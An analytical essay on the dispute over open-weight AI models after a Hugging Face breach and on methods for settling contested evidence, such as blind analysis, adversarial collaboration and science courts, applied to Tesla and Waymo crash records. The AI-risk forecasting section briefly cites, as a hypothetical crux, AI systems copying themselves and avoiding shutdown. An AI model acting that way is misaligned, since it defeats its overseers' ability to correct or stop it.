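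Accounts differ on who organised the letter. Willison names Microsoft, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) names NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, published in August, called OpenAI "conspicuously absent" from the signatories, although OpenAI had signed by then.

The letter makes the same argument about defence without mentioning the breach. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses. The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights, but warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. NVIDIA linked the argument to the breach more directly on July 27, when it launched an alliance of companies to develop open security tools.

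The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's site. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. Amodei called instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

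Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected two claims he read in it, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wanted to settle the question by testing. The letter is slightly more cautious than his reading suggests, because it says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But it states without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability, and it doesn't measure how much they help attackers.

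Amodei's testing proposal sounds neutral between open and closed models, but its effect would depend on the details. If testers examined each model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it, a capable open model might fail. A closed model with the same underlying ability could pass if testers counted its owner's monitoring. That difference may be justified, but it could in effect ban the most capable open models. Platformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both lobbied for restrictions on open models, with OpenAI targeting Chinese ones. Anthropic's denial concerns only a ban, so it and Platformer's report can both be true.

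### What each company stood to gain

Every company in this argument had money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) and Axios describe most of the interests below. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports the request for computing.

| Company | Signed the letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
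| Hugging Face | At first publication | Hosts open models; on July 25 asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing for cyber defence |
| NVIDIA | At first publication | More models mean more demand for its chips, while large closed developers are designing their own |
| Replit | At first publication | Builds its product on other companies' models and gains when they get cheaper |
| OpenAI | Within days | Sells mostly closed models, but gains if the government interferes less with releases |
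| Google | Within days | Sells mostly closed models |
| Anthropic | No | Sells closed models, and open competitors put pressure on its prices before a planned stock-market listing |

Researchers have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) writes that open models are a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. He suspects that the computing power Hugging Face requested would have drawn users to its platform.

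Axios says that how a company makes money can help predict its position. That works for Hugging Face and NVIDIA, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic refused to sign while OpenAI and Google, which also depend on selling closed models, agreed. Anthropic may have been more worried about misuse, or the other two may have thought that signing was easy and good for their image. The companies' revenues don't show which explanation is right, and they have no bearing on whether GLM-5.2 analysed the evidence or whether OpenAI's test was badly isolated.

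### The older dispute over open and closed software

The letter says open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Engineers argued about this for decades. The open-source movement claimed that many readers would catch errors, and supporters of closed code replied that attackers would be reading too. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that under ideal assumptions the two effects cancel out.

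His argument starts with a large program that has many bugs. After *t* hours of testing, the chance of finding another bug in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. Suppose that hiding the code makes every search λ times slower. Then *t* hours of testing find only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours would have found with open code, so more bugs remain. An attacker who could read the code would find them at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker can't read it either, so their search is also λ times slower and the rate returns to *K*/*t*.

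With *K* equal to 1, for example, an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of finding a bug in an open program that has had 1,000 hours of testing. If secrecy makes searching ten times slower, the same testing is equivalent to only 100 hours on the open program. Someone who could read the code would then have a 1 in 100 chance each hour, but the attacker searches at a tenth of that speed, so the chance is again 1 in 1,000.

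Anderson presented this as an ideal case for identifying what makes real systems differ. The balance shifts if testers and attackers look for different kinds of bugs, or if few skilled people read the open code. It also shifts if a vendor delays a costly repair because nobody outside can see the problem, or if users are slow to install it. Most of these factors depend on how people behave, so they can favour either open or closed code.

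In work published in 2009 and 2011, the information systems researcher Guido Schryen compared published vulnerabilities and their patches in widely used open and closed software, including browsers, operating systems and office programs. He found that patching depended mainly on the policy of the vendor or project, not on whether the code was open. The study counts against any general claim that either kind of software is safer, though it doesn't prove that openness has no effect, because it covered only 17 packages and could not count unpublished flaws.

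### What carries over to model weights

Schryen's finding fits the breach fairly well. Anthropic's rules on refusals and OpenAI's failure to monitor its test were matters of company policy. Both companies' models were closed, but a closed developer could choose better policies on refusals and monitoring, and an open developer could test its models just as carelessly.

But his evidence on patching applies poorly to open-weight models. People who run open-source software usually want its security repairs and install them, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version and can keep the old one. The benefit of readable code doesn't apply well either. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of source code, but nobody can yet read billions of weights in that way. Outsiders can still test how an open model behaves and retrain it, which is valuable, but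 retraining is costly. Artzi notes that open-source software runs mostly on donated labour, while training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy.

The biggest difference is that Anderson's attackers and defenders were searching the same program for its own bugs, while the main worry in the dispute over weights is that people will use a model to find bugs in everyone else's software. His arithmetic can be extended to that case. If a new model makes both sides' searches ten times faster, the attacker's chance of finding a bug in a program that has already had 1,000 hours of testing rises at once from 1 in 1,000 per hour to 1 in 100. It returns to 1 in 1,000 only after defenders have spent 900 hours testing with the new model. Both sides have equal tools throughout, as Delangue wants, yet attackers gain until the defenders catch up. Defenders never catch up on software that nobody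 maintains, and Hugging Face itself pointed out in an April article how much old device software is unmaintained.

Defenders would be safer if they got a model before attackers did. Uren reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected security firms and researchers early access to advanced models so they can look for bugs. A developer of open models could do the same before publishing the weights. But early access helps only the defenders a company selects, and OpenAI didn't add Hugging Face to its programme until after the breach.

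## Methods for settling disputes between committed sides

People drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face breach partly because few had committed in advance to what evidence would count against their view. Scientists, crash investigators and policy advisers have developed several methods for getting usable answers from people who favor a particular result. Physicists and accident investigators have relied on some of these methods for decades, but governments have barely tried the most ambitious one, the science court.

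### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

Analysts, like the readers of the gun-control table, may check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one. The final answer may then be biased even if each correction is legitimate, because the analysts' hopes determined when they stopped checking. A blind analysis hides the result, or the identity of the parties, from analysts until they have finalized their method.

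The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An earlier experiment had found a value about 2.4 parts per million away from the theoretical prediction. Many physicists had reason to hope the gap was real, because it could be a sign of undiscovered particles. The experiment depends on timing how fast the muons' spins turn in a magnetic field. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) explains that the main clock therefore ran slightly off its normal rate, by an amount that only two people outside the collaboration knew. Fermilab scientists who did not work on the experiment checked the locked clock every week, according to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020).

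*Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes a second hidden shift that each analysis group added to its answer. The group chose a phrase, and a program converted it into a shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction, without showing the group the number. If a correction moved the group's displayed answer from 12 to 14, the group could see that the correction mattered, but not whether it brought the true answer closer to the theory. The collaboration revealed the clock's real rate only after its members unanimously agreed that the analysis was ready.

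*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a final value accurate to 127 parts per billion, better than the experiment's target. The team also found three corrections to its earlier results, including one for a sign error, and all three moved those results in the same direction. It had finalised the corrections before it could see the new value. Otherwise, the shared direction might suggest that the team had adjusted its old results to match the new one.

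Blinding protected the measurement but not the prediction it was compared with. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) recounts that in 2025 theorists replaced an estimate based on other experiments' data with one based on large computer calculations. In units of 10⁻¹¹, this raised one component of the prediction from 6,931 to 7,132. The measured value is now about 38 units above the prediction, which is less than the prediction's uncertainty of 62. The famous gap between prediction and measurement therefore disappeared because the baseline changed. Much of the argument about Tesla's crash rates and the marginal risk of open models is also about baselines, so blinding the analysts would leave much of it unresolved.

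The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed in *Nature* in 2015 that more fields adopt blind analysis, in which the analyst works with disguised data. Their list of motives that distort conclusions, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, includes supporting one's own theory, refuting competitors and avoiding "odd" results. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, the method needs at least two people, one to disguise the data and another to design the analysis. The analyst can still adapt it to unexpected features of the data, but without knowing which side each change would help.

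Crash records would be hard to disguise. Most analysts would recognize Waymo even if it were labeled "Company A", since no other American company has driven tens of millions of driverless miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. A data manager could instead randomly reassign the crashes among companies while the analysts wrote their rules for what to count, then restore the true assignments. This would work less well with data that are already public, because the analysts may already know the results.

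The best evidence for hiding identities comes from peer review. In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Reviewers saw only the laureate's name, only the junior author's name, or neither. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the junior author's.

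A gap of 42 percentage points is hard to justify when the reviewers could read the whole paper. Part of it could be reasonable, since a strong track record is some evidence that a paper is sound. The experiment used only one paper and tested deference to status rather than loyalty to a camp. Still, the result is a good reason to remove company names before people judge crash descriptions, even if some readers can guess the names.

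### Designing a study with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance what each expects. In an early case, published in 1988, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. With their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared their procedures and traced much of the conflict to how their experimenters assigned goals. Erez's experimenters had assigned them curtly, while Latham's had explained the reasons for them.

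The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the method its name. In 2001 he published a study with an opponent, Ralph Hertwig, and an arbiter, Barbara Mellers. They tested whether a well-known error in judging probabilities disappears when people are asked about numbers of cases instead. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what some of the results meant.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported that beliefs had changed, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent's view more than their own. Some should have said this if the results had favoured each side about equally often and everyone had judged them evenly. People whose side did badly may have been less willing to answer, but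 some participants may also have let their loyalties affect how they interpreted the joint results.

The same scholars mostly found the projects harder than ordinary research but better in quality, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing another. These are participants' opinions of their own work, and the sample includes nobody who had abandoned a collaboration.

A successful collaboration can also replace a simple dispute with a more accurate but less satisfying answer. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, update their beliefs less in response to evidence. An early version of the paper had the subtitle "The Answer Depends on the Question".

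### The Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious example so far is Cogitate, which compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

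Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions and the pass-or-fail criteria, which the group registered in advance. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. They recruited 256 people, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors in 102 and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. For the imaging and magnetic-sensor recordings, they refined the analysis on a third of the usable data and ran the final tests on the rest.

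Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results of three tests:

| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex is necessary | The back of the brain is enough | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the prefrontal cortex held little about which way a face was turned |
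| What happens while an image stays in view? | Brief prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | Steady activity at the back throughout | Steady activity at the back for the type of image, but not its orientation; generally no prefrontal burst when it disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise the image, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | The planned measure supported neither; a further measure found the brief prefrontal link |

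Both theories failed on something important, and the neutral researchers declined to name a winner. In the paper's discussion, they give their view first, and then each side interprets the results. This is a better outcome than separate experiments in which each side confirmed its own theory.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, which either side could revise while keeping its central idea. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three predictions "quite peripheral" for this reason. Compromise may contribute to the problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate adversarial collaboration, explains that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers away from what each theory is mainly about.

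The joint test did not end the dispute. The organisers presented their first results in June 2023, and that September more than 100 academics, some of whom worked on rival theories, signed a public letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to press coverage that treated it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had not tested its core. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and considered what could be learned from the dispute.

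The signatories' criticism of integrated information theory's core had some merit, since Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the core is hard to test directly. But workspace theory's core is also hard to test directly, and the letter did not call that theory pseudoscience. This alone does not prove a double standard, because the signatories had other objections to integrated information theory, including its implication that some very simple systems are conscious. Calling the theory pseudoscience was still a poor response to the experiment, because it shifted the argument from which predictions had failed to who belonged in the field.

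*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with a plan to compare the theories in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include supporters of both.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, while the sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks they read, wrote and argued on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

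| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups' median estimates for 2100 fell by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group's estimate fell, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

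The organisers also asked participants to find cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that answering one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030, so no observation before then could bring them much closer.

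Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect group loyalty, but people also reasonably learn from those whose judgement they trust.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* as a study of the method's limits. The project was itself limited by its size and by the mismatch between the groups, since most of the sceptics were professional generalists and all the worried participants were specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the worried participants. The project is good evidence that eight weeks of careful argument may hardly move committed people, but weaker evidence about which side was biased, because the two groups started from such different beliefs.

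### Letting a manufacturer supply facts but not conclusions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major US transport accidents, and it often needs help from companies it may end up blaming. For example, the manufacturer may be the only organisation that can decode a vehicle's data. Under the NTSB's party system, such a company joins the investigation as a party and sends technical staff to help collect and check the facts. NTSB staff then analyse them without the parties, and the board decides the probable cause. A party may submit proposed conclusions, but it must agree not to release information about the investigation on its own.

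Tesla lost its place in one investigation over that last rule. On March 23, 2018, a Model X using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla said publicly that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash and that he had received warnings earlier in the drive. Both statements were true, but in its preliminary report that June, the NTSB added that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash and that the car had detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds. By leaving out these details, Tesla had made Huang look more clearly at fault.

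The NTSB (2018) described the breach in a letter to Musk. On April 6 its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had warned Musk by telephone that companies that broke the rules usually lost their party status, and Musk had replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party. About four days later, Tesla issued another statement without consulting the agency. In the letter, the NTSB called this statement incomplete and "analytical in nature", and said that it contained speculation about the cause. Sumwalt told Musk on April 11 that Tesla had lost its party status.

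Tesla said it had withdrawn from the investigation because its agreement with the NTSB kept it from telling the public about Autopilot (Business Insurance, *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*). *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the company was trying to pre-empt its removal. Tesla also accused the agency of caring more about headlines than safety, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2018). Tesla's general point was reasonable, since delay can keep useful safety information from drivers. But in its statements, Tesla had gone beyond warning drivers and argued about the cause of a crash for which it might be liable.

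Because it lost party status, Tesla might not see some of the investigators' information before the public did, according to Reuters' *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018). The NTSB said it would keep working with Tesla on two other investigations, so the penalty was limited.

In 2020 the NTSB concluded that both the car and the driver had contributed to the crash, which contradicted people who blamed only one of them. It found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not responded because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers and California's failure to repair a damaged crash cushion.

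The party system's main weakness is that a company can influence a conclusion through the facts it supplies. RAND warned about such conflicts of interest in a study of NTSB aviation investigations around 2000. The process is also slow, and took nearly two years in Huang's case. It explains individual crashes, so it can't show whether one company's cars crash more often than another's.

### Science courts

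Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed in 1967 that the government should create an institution to judge the factual side of technical disputes. A presidential advisory task force that he chaired published a detailed plan for a "science court" in 1976:

1. A government agency facing a decision picks a dispute and appoints an advocate for each side.
2. Each advocate lists factual claims, and the other side accepts or challenges each one.
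3. The advocates present evidence on the remaining claims and cross-examine each other.
4. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, publish their judgement of the facts.
5. Elected officials or regulators decide the policy.

The advocates are allowed to be biased, because the judges are supposed to supply the neutrality.

The federal government never held a full trial of the science court. In the late 1970s Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota offered one to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line, but the sides could not agree on its terms and it never met. In the mid-1980s Kantrowitz and the political scientist Roger Masters ran smaller experiments at Dartmouth College, in which opposing experts examined each other's claims about President Reagan's planned missile shield. These attempts are too few to show whether a science court would change the minds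 of many people who did not attend.

The main objection to science courts is that facts and values are hard to separate. The Minnesota farmers also cared about whether the line was needed and who could put it on their land. A court limited to health effects would have left out much of the disagreement, but people could still have thought its verdict settled the whole dispute.

Values also affect how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must consider how serious a mistake would be when they decide whether to accept a claim. OpenAI's early biology trial raised the same problem, since a strict statistical threshold reduced false alarms but made real dangers easier to miss. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a claim is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what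 to do.

Jeffrey's reply is a good one, and a science court could follow it by publishing probabilities instead of verdicts. But somebody would still have to define the terms. Tesla's definition of a major collision can exclude a crash that kills a pedestrian, so a court could calculate the rate of major collisions correctly and still leave out some pedestrian deaths. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of interviews about AI risk, treats definitions as a source of disagreement separate from facts, causes and morals. A science court would therefore work best after both sides had agreed on definitions. Even then, the list of claims that neither side challenged might be more useful than the judges' rulings.

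### Written plans, scored forecasts and bets

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their questions and methods before they see the data. This makes it harder to measure ten outcomes and report only the one that worked. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before registration became standard around 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that fall, but it is consistent with researchers having less freedom to choose a favourable outcome.

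A preregistered plan can still be bad or unfair. A carmaker could register a plan to compare crashes that set off its cars' airbags with other drivers' crashes that required a tow, follow the plan exactly and still mislead people. Preregistration also doesn't ensure that analysts agree. The many teams that studied immigration submitted their plans in advance and still reached widely different results. Preregistration offers little protection when researchers have already seen the data, as most people following the robotaxi dispute have.

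Forecasters can commit themselves to a probability. The Brier score measures their error as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability they gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain. In general, someone who believes the probability is *q* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

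Paying people for correct answers can also reduce some partisan disagreements. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half, which suggests that many people had been answering to support their party rather than saying what they believed. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later found that most of the gap remained with payment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

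Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the You On AI Field Guide, describes a 2025 review of an earlier contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to a set of AI benchmark results that later occurred. This is a reason to trust their short-term forecasts about AI less, but it does not establish the risk of catastrophe by 2100, because someone can underestimate technical progress and still be right about its consequences.

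Bets have the same limitation, and their wording matters even more. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus reports that the Cogitate results supported the concession. Conceding did not require Koch to give up integrated information theory, which he favours, because the bet was not about which theory was right.

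In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000 on whether Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could, would be on sale or carrying passengers in major cities by 2030. Waymo's service is Level 4, so it would not settle the bet however far it spread, and neither outcome would show whether cars need lidar. A useful bet on the sensor dispute would have to specify which crashes count, the roads and mileage covered, and the baseline for comparison, much as researchers are meant to do under the RAVE checklist. Negotiating those terms might be more informative than the result, because people who can't agree on them may have found the real source of their disagreement.

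### The methods compared

| Method | Distortion it addresses | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind analysis | Adjusting the method until the result is welcome | Someone trusted must disguise the data before the analysts see them | Good record in physics, little testing elsewhere |
| Hiding identities | Judging work by who produced it | Readers may guess the identity, and lose useful information about track records | Strong for status in one peer-review experiment, untested for crash reports |
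| Adversarial collaboration | Designing a test that favours one's own side | Months or years of work, and opponents willing to take part | Moderate for better studies, weak for changing minds |
| Separating facts from analysis | Letting an interested company write the conclusion | Slow, and the company still supplies many of the facts | Decades of use, but no controlled comparison |
| Science court | Mixing factual claims with policy preferences | Both sides must accept the questions, definitions and judges | Very weak, because governments have barely tried it |
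| Preregistration | Choosing the outcome or method after seeing the data | Less freedom to adapt, and little use with familiar data | Moderate, mainly from medical trials |
| Scored forecasts and bets | Claiming more confidence than one has, or changing the claim later | Questions must have precise terms and an answer within a few years | Moderate for partisan claims, weak for distant risks |

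## What the cases share, where they differ, and a procedure for judging the next one

The seven disputes concern different technologies, but in each one important evidence was missing, and people on both sides filled the gap with guesses that suited them.

| Dispute | Claim | What was missing | Who held the data | How each side used the gap | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driver assistance | It makes driving several times safer | Matching crash definitions, mileage by road type, descriptions | Tesla | Tesla compared airbag crashes with tow-aways; critics cited crash counts without mileage | Tesla's figures by road type |
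| Austin robotaxis | They crash several times as often as people | Descriptions, full mileage | Tesla | Critics assumed the worst; supporters blamed other drivers | The release of 17 descriptions |
| Waymo's record | Its cars crash less than people do | A baseline covering the same kinds of crash | Waymo (mileage), governments (crash reports) | Critics counted scrapes that people rarely report; admirers credited lidar | The insurers' recount |
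| Sensor tests | Cars need lidar, or cameras are enough | A test that changes only the sensor | Carmakers | Each side credited or blamed the sensors for a whole car's result | Very little so far |
| Misuse of open weights | Publishing weights helps attackers | Internet-only control groups, then enough participants | Researchers and AI companies | Critics counted all dangerous answers as added risk; defenders read inconclusive trials as proof of safety | Larger randomised trials |
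| US tests of Chinese models | Chinese models are weaker and less secure | Safeguard tests of similar American open models | CAISI | Officials blamed nationality; doubters pointed to the politics | Separate British tests |
| Hugging Face breach | It shows that open, or closed, models are safer | The attacker's identity, then the details of the failed test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Each side drew the lesson it already believed | Both companies' accounts, on the facts only |

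New records, a recount or a better comparison narrowed every dispute except the one over sensors, but didn't end any of them. The insurers' recount answered the main objection to Waymo's own figures, yet *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) still presented the finding as weakly supported. Hughes has a point that crash data on self-driving cars are harder to sort through than data on human drivers, and the institute made the same complaint.

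### The recurring errors

People on both sides treated claims about a whole system as claims about one design choice. Critics of Tesla blamed its robotaxi crashes on the lack of lidar, and Tesla's fans credited cameras when its cars won the Chinese highway test. In the AI cases, people blamed a model's country of origin for weaknesses that came from testing it without its owner's filters, and judged closed models in general by one company's badly isolated test.

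They also chose baselines after seeing the result. On February 18, 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers. Eight days later Fortune (2026), which had carried that article, was giving a range of four to eight times, based on the same crashes and mileage but a different human baseline. Tesla has done the same in its own favour. According to Motorhead, the company was still promoting "nine times fewer major collisions" in November 2026, although the fairest comparison in its European dossier gives about half as many. Most of these baselines suit some purpose, so arguing about them once the result is known rarely settles anything.

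The third error was to treat withheld data as proof. ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* points out that without descriptions or software versions, nobody outside Tesla can separate highway Autopilot crashes from city crashes under FSD. That is a good reason to demand the records, but it doesn't show what is in them. The average speed in the 17 Austin crash descriptions that Tesla later released was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire.

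Missing detail can also make a record look better than it is. Compton reported that in July 2026 Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles without defining "notable". Even if the claim was true, it showed little about safety. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the rule of three: if nothing happens in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 380,000 miles, that is 7.9 incidents per million miles, or one every 127,000. By Tesla's figures, average American drivers have a tow-away crash about every 700,000 miles, so a fleet with more than five times their crash rate could have had the same clean record.

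### Where cars and AI models differ

Self-driving cars crash often enough for the crashes to be counted. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 180 in all. Serious misuse of AI models is harder to count because it is rare and attackers try to hide it. Developers of open-weight models also can't measure how much their models are used, the equivalent of miles driven, because people run copies on their own computers.

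The baselines also change at different speeds. Human drivers crash at roughly the same rate from year to year, so a two-year study can still use the baseline it started with. The best open-weight model already available can change within weeks.

The most important difference is that regulators can still get a car fixed or taken off the road after its release. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and records no crashes linked to the complaint. The agency may deny the petition, but if it found a defect, it could press for a recall, and Tesla could update or park every car. Nobody can update or withdraw every copy of an AI model once its weights are published. A government can therefore let a robotaxi service grow while it collects evidence,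 but it has to collect most of the evidence on a dangerous open-weight model before release.

### The procedure

The methods that scientists and accident investigators use can be combined into one procedure. Nobody appears to have applied all of it to either dispute, so it is an unproven proposal.

1. Write down the claim and the decision it is meant to serve.
2. Have each side name a result that would change its mind.
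3. Fix the baseline and the severity threshold.
4. Get the raw records.
5. Hide names from the people who classify incidents.
6. Have both sides run the agreed analysis.
7. Publish the remaining disagreements, with a date for review.

The order of the steps matters. Lin and colleagues argue that evaluators often start with the data they happen to have, when they should start with the claim and work out what evidence it requires. Steps 2 and 3 come before step 4 because people who have already seen the records know which baseline will help them.

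### A camera-only fleet against a multi-sensor fleet

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether to charge a camera-only robotaxi fleet more than one that also uses radar and lidar. It only needs to assess a system claim, that the multi-sensor fleet, as its owner runs it today, has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The insurer decides that a difference smaller than 25% wouldn't affect its prices. A legislature deciding whether to require lidar would need evidence for a design claim.

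Next, each side makes a written commitment. Supporters of the camera-only fleet agree to accept that the multi-sensor fleet is safer if its crash rate is lower and the 95% interval excludes equal rates. Supporters of the multi-sensor fleet agree to stop claiming a large advantage if the interval excludes a reduction of 25% or more. If neither happens, both sides accept that the question is still open. Someone who can't name a result that would change their mind may have a legitimate objection based on values, but has no reason to take part in a factual test.

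The two fleets must be compared in the same cities, on the same types of road and at similar hours. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could crash more often without driving any worse. Both sides also agree to count only driverless miles, including those with no passenger, and to count crashes regardless of fault.

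The severity threshold also needs to be fixed first, so that neither side can pick the count it prefers. Of the eight Cybercab crashes that Loynds reported, the four in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a human driver. A critic could cite all eight crashes, while a supporter could say that the driverless cars had injured nobody.

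Waymo offers a useful model for publishing raw records. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) list downloadable files of its miles by location and of its crashes with their federal report numbers, so outsiders can trace each crash to the public federal file. Tesla mostly announces totals. On September 3, 2026, it said its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In early December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. If it does, dividing driverless crashes by it would give a crash rate that is much too low.

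Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the federal crash descriptions they read had some information removed. They want companies to report mileage by month, location and whether anyone was supervising, and to state in each crash report whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. They also want NHTSA to stop companies from withholding entire descriptions. With those changes, an outsider could do most of this step without either company's help.

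### How many miles the comparison needs

Suppose the camera-only fleet's true rate is 2.0 police-reportable crashes per million miles and the multi-sensor fleet's is 1.5, or 25% lower. Both numbers are invented. The study should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

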